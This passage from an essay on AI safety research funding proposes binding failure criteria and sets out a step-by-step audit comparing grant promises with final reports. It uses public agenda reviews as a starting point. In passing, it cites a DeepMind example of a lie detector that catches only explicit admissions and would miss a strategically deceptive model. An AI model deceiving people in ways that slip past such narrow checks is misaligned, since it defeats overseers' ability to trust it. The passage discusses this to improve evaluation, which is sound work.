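The last prediction is that binding commitments will reduce undeclared changes more than statements that nobody checks. It draws on evidence that registered reports seem to restrain researchers more than preregistration badges do. In AI safety, a funder could agree with a team on what would count as failure, compare the final report with that agreement, and promise not to hold an honest failure against the team's next application. The prediction would be wrong if teams with such agreements reported as few failures and as many unannounced new benefits as similar teams that had only filed a statement.

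Under Ngo's looser proposal, people would state publicly which beliefs their big decisions depend on, then either admit when those beliefs turn out to be false or announce that their reasons have changed. He prefers individuals to do this because group statements tend to leave nobody accountable. This would give critics the dated record they lack, but the badge comparison suggests that it may not change much unless somebody checks the record later.

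A binding commitment can also hold a team to a bad test. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". The detector would pass its test but miss any model that deceived people strategically. A team using this test could follow its plan exactly, report the result honestly and still be wrong about the benefit.

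### An audit of impact claims

Grant applications would be the best record for testing these predictions, but most of them are private, so a funder would have to cooperate.

Some funders publish their reasons for making grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) explains a round of 21 grants worth $875,150. These explanations are dated, but they record what the fund hoped for, which may differ from what applicants promised.

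Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) looked back at the fund's first two rounds in those years. He used public information and consulted few other people, partly to see how much he could find out that way. He decided not to publish one version of his evaluations because a mistaken verdict could hurt a grantee who had taken a sensible risk. An auditor could avoid this harm by publishing rates without names. Gringras and Salahshoor similarly decided in advance not to single out any bad papers.

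With access to the applications, an audit could work like this:

1. The auditors include every research grant from a set of past rounds, even those that never led to a report.
2. One coder reads each application and records the promised benefit, whether the route is direct or indirect, and what would have counted as failure. Promises that no result could contradict go into a separate category.
3. A second coder, who hasn't seen the application, records the benefits claimed in the final report.
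4. A third coder reads only the technical results and decides whether the main method worked.
5. The auditors compare the records, mark each promise as kept, weakened or dropped, list any new benefits, and note which changes the report declared.
6. New coders repeat the work on a sample, and the auditors publish how often the two sets of coders disagreed.

The coders work separately because someone who knows that a project failed may be quicker to see its claimed benefits as excuses. The auditors should also test their rules on grants outside the sample. Zhu had to settle six questions about the coding rules after the first pass, and an auditor who does this with the main data can be accused of adjusting the rules to fit that data.

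Testing the drift prediction would require a fairly large sample. If 30% of projects with null results moved from a direct to an indirect route, compared with 10% of the others, the auditors would need about 60 projects in each group, or 120 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. That is nearly six rounds the size of the one in April 2019, even if every grant were for research with a direct aim. If half the applications were too vague to code, the auditors would need 240 applications.

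Anyone could start sooner by using the public lists of AI safety agendas published each year since 2023. The first, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, included a one-sentence summary and a theory of change for agendas. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* updated it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also tracks work that didn't succeed, and lists critiques and funders for many entries.

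The *Pragmatic interpretability* entry in the 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety says that researchers can quickly develop tools for monitoring and controlling models, with "immediate, measurable impact" on problems such as detecting hidden goals. An auditor could code this theory of change as a direct route. But it gives no measure or deadline, so it would be hard to say in 2028 whether the promise had failed.

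The lists are weaker evidence than applications because they are other people's summaries of what researchers intend. The reviewers say they are not specialists in most of the topics, and they spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025. They also reorganised the categories between editions. A theory of change may therefore differ only because somebody else wrote it or because the agenda now includes different projects. An auditor could use the lists to find apparent changes, then check each one against the researchers' own papers and posts.

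The DeepMind team would be a useful test of the audit method because it announced its change of aim between the 2024 and 2025 editions. If an auditor compared the two editions and missed the announced change, the method would not be sensitive enough to find unannounced changes.
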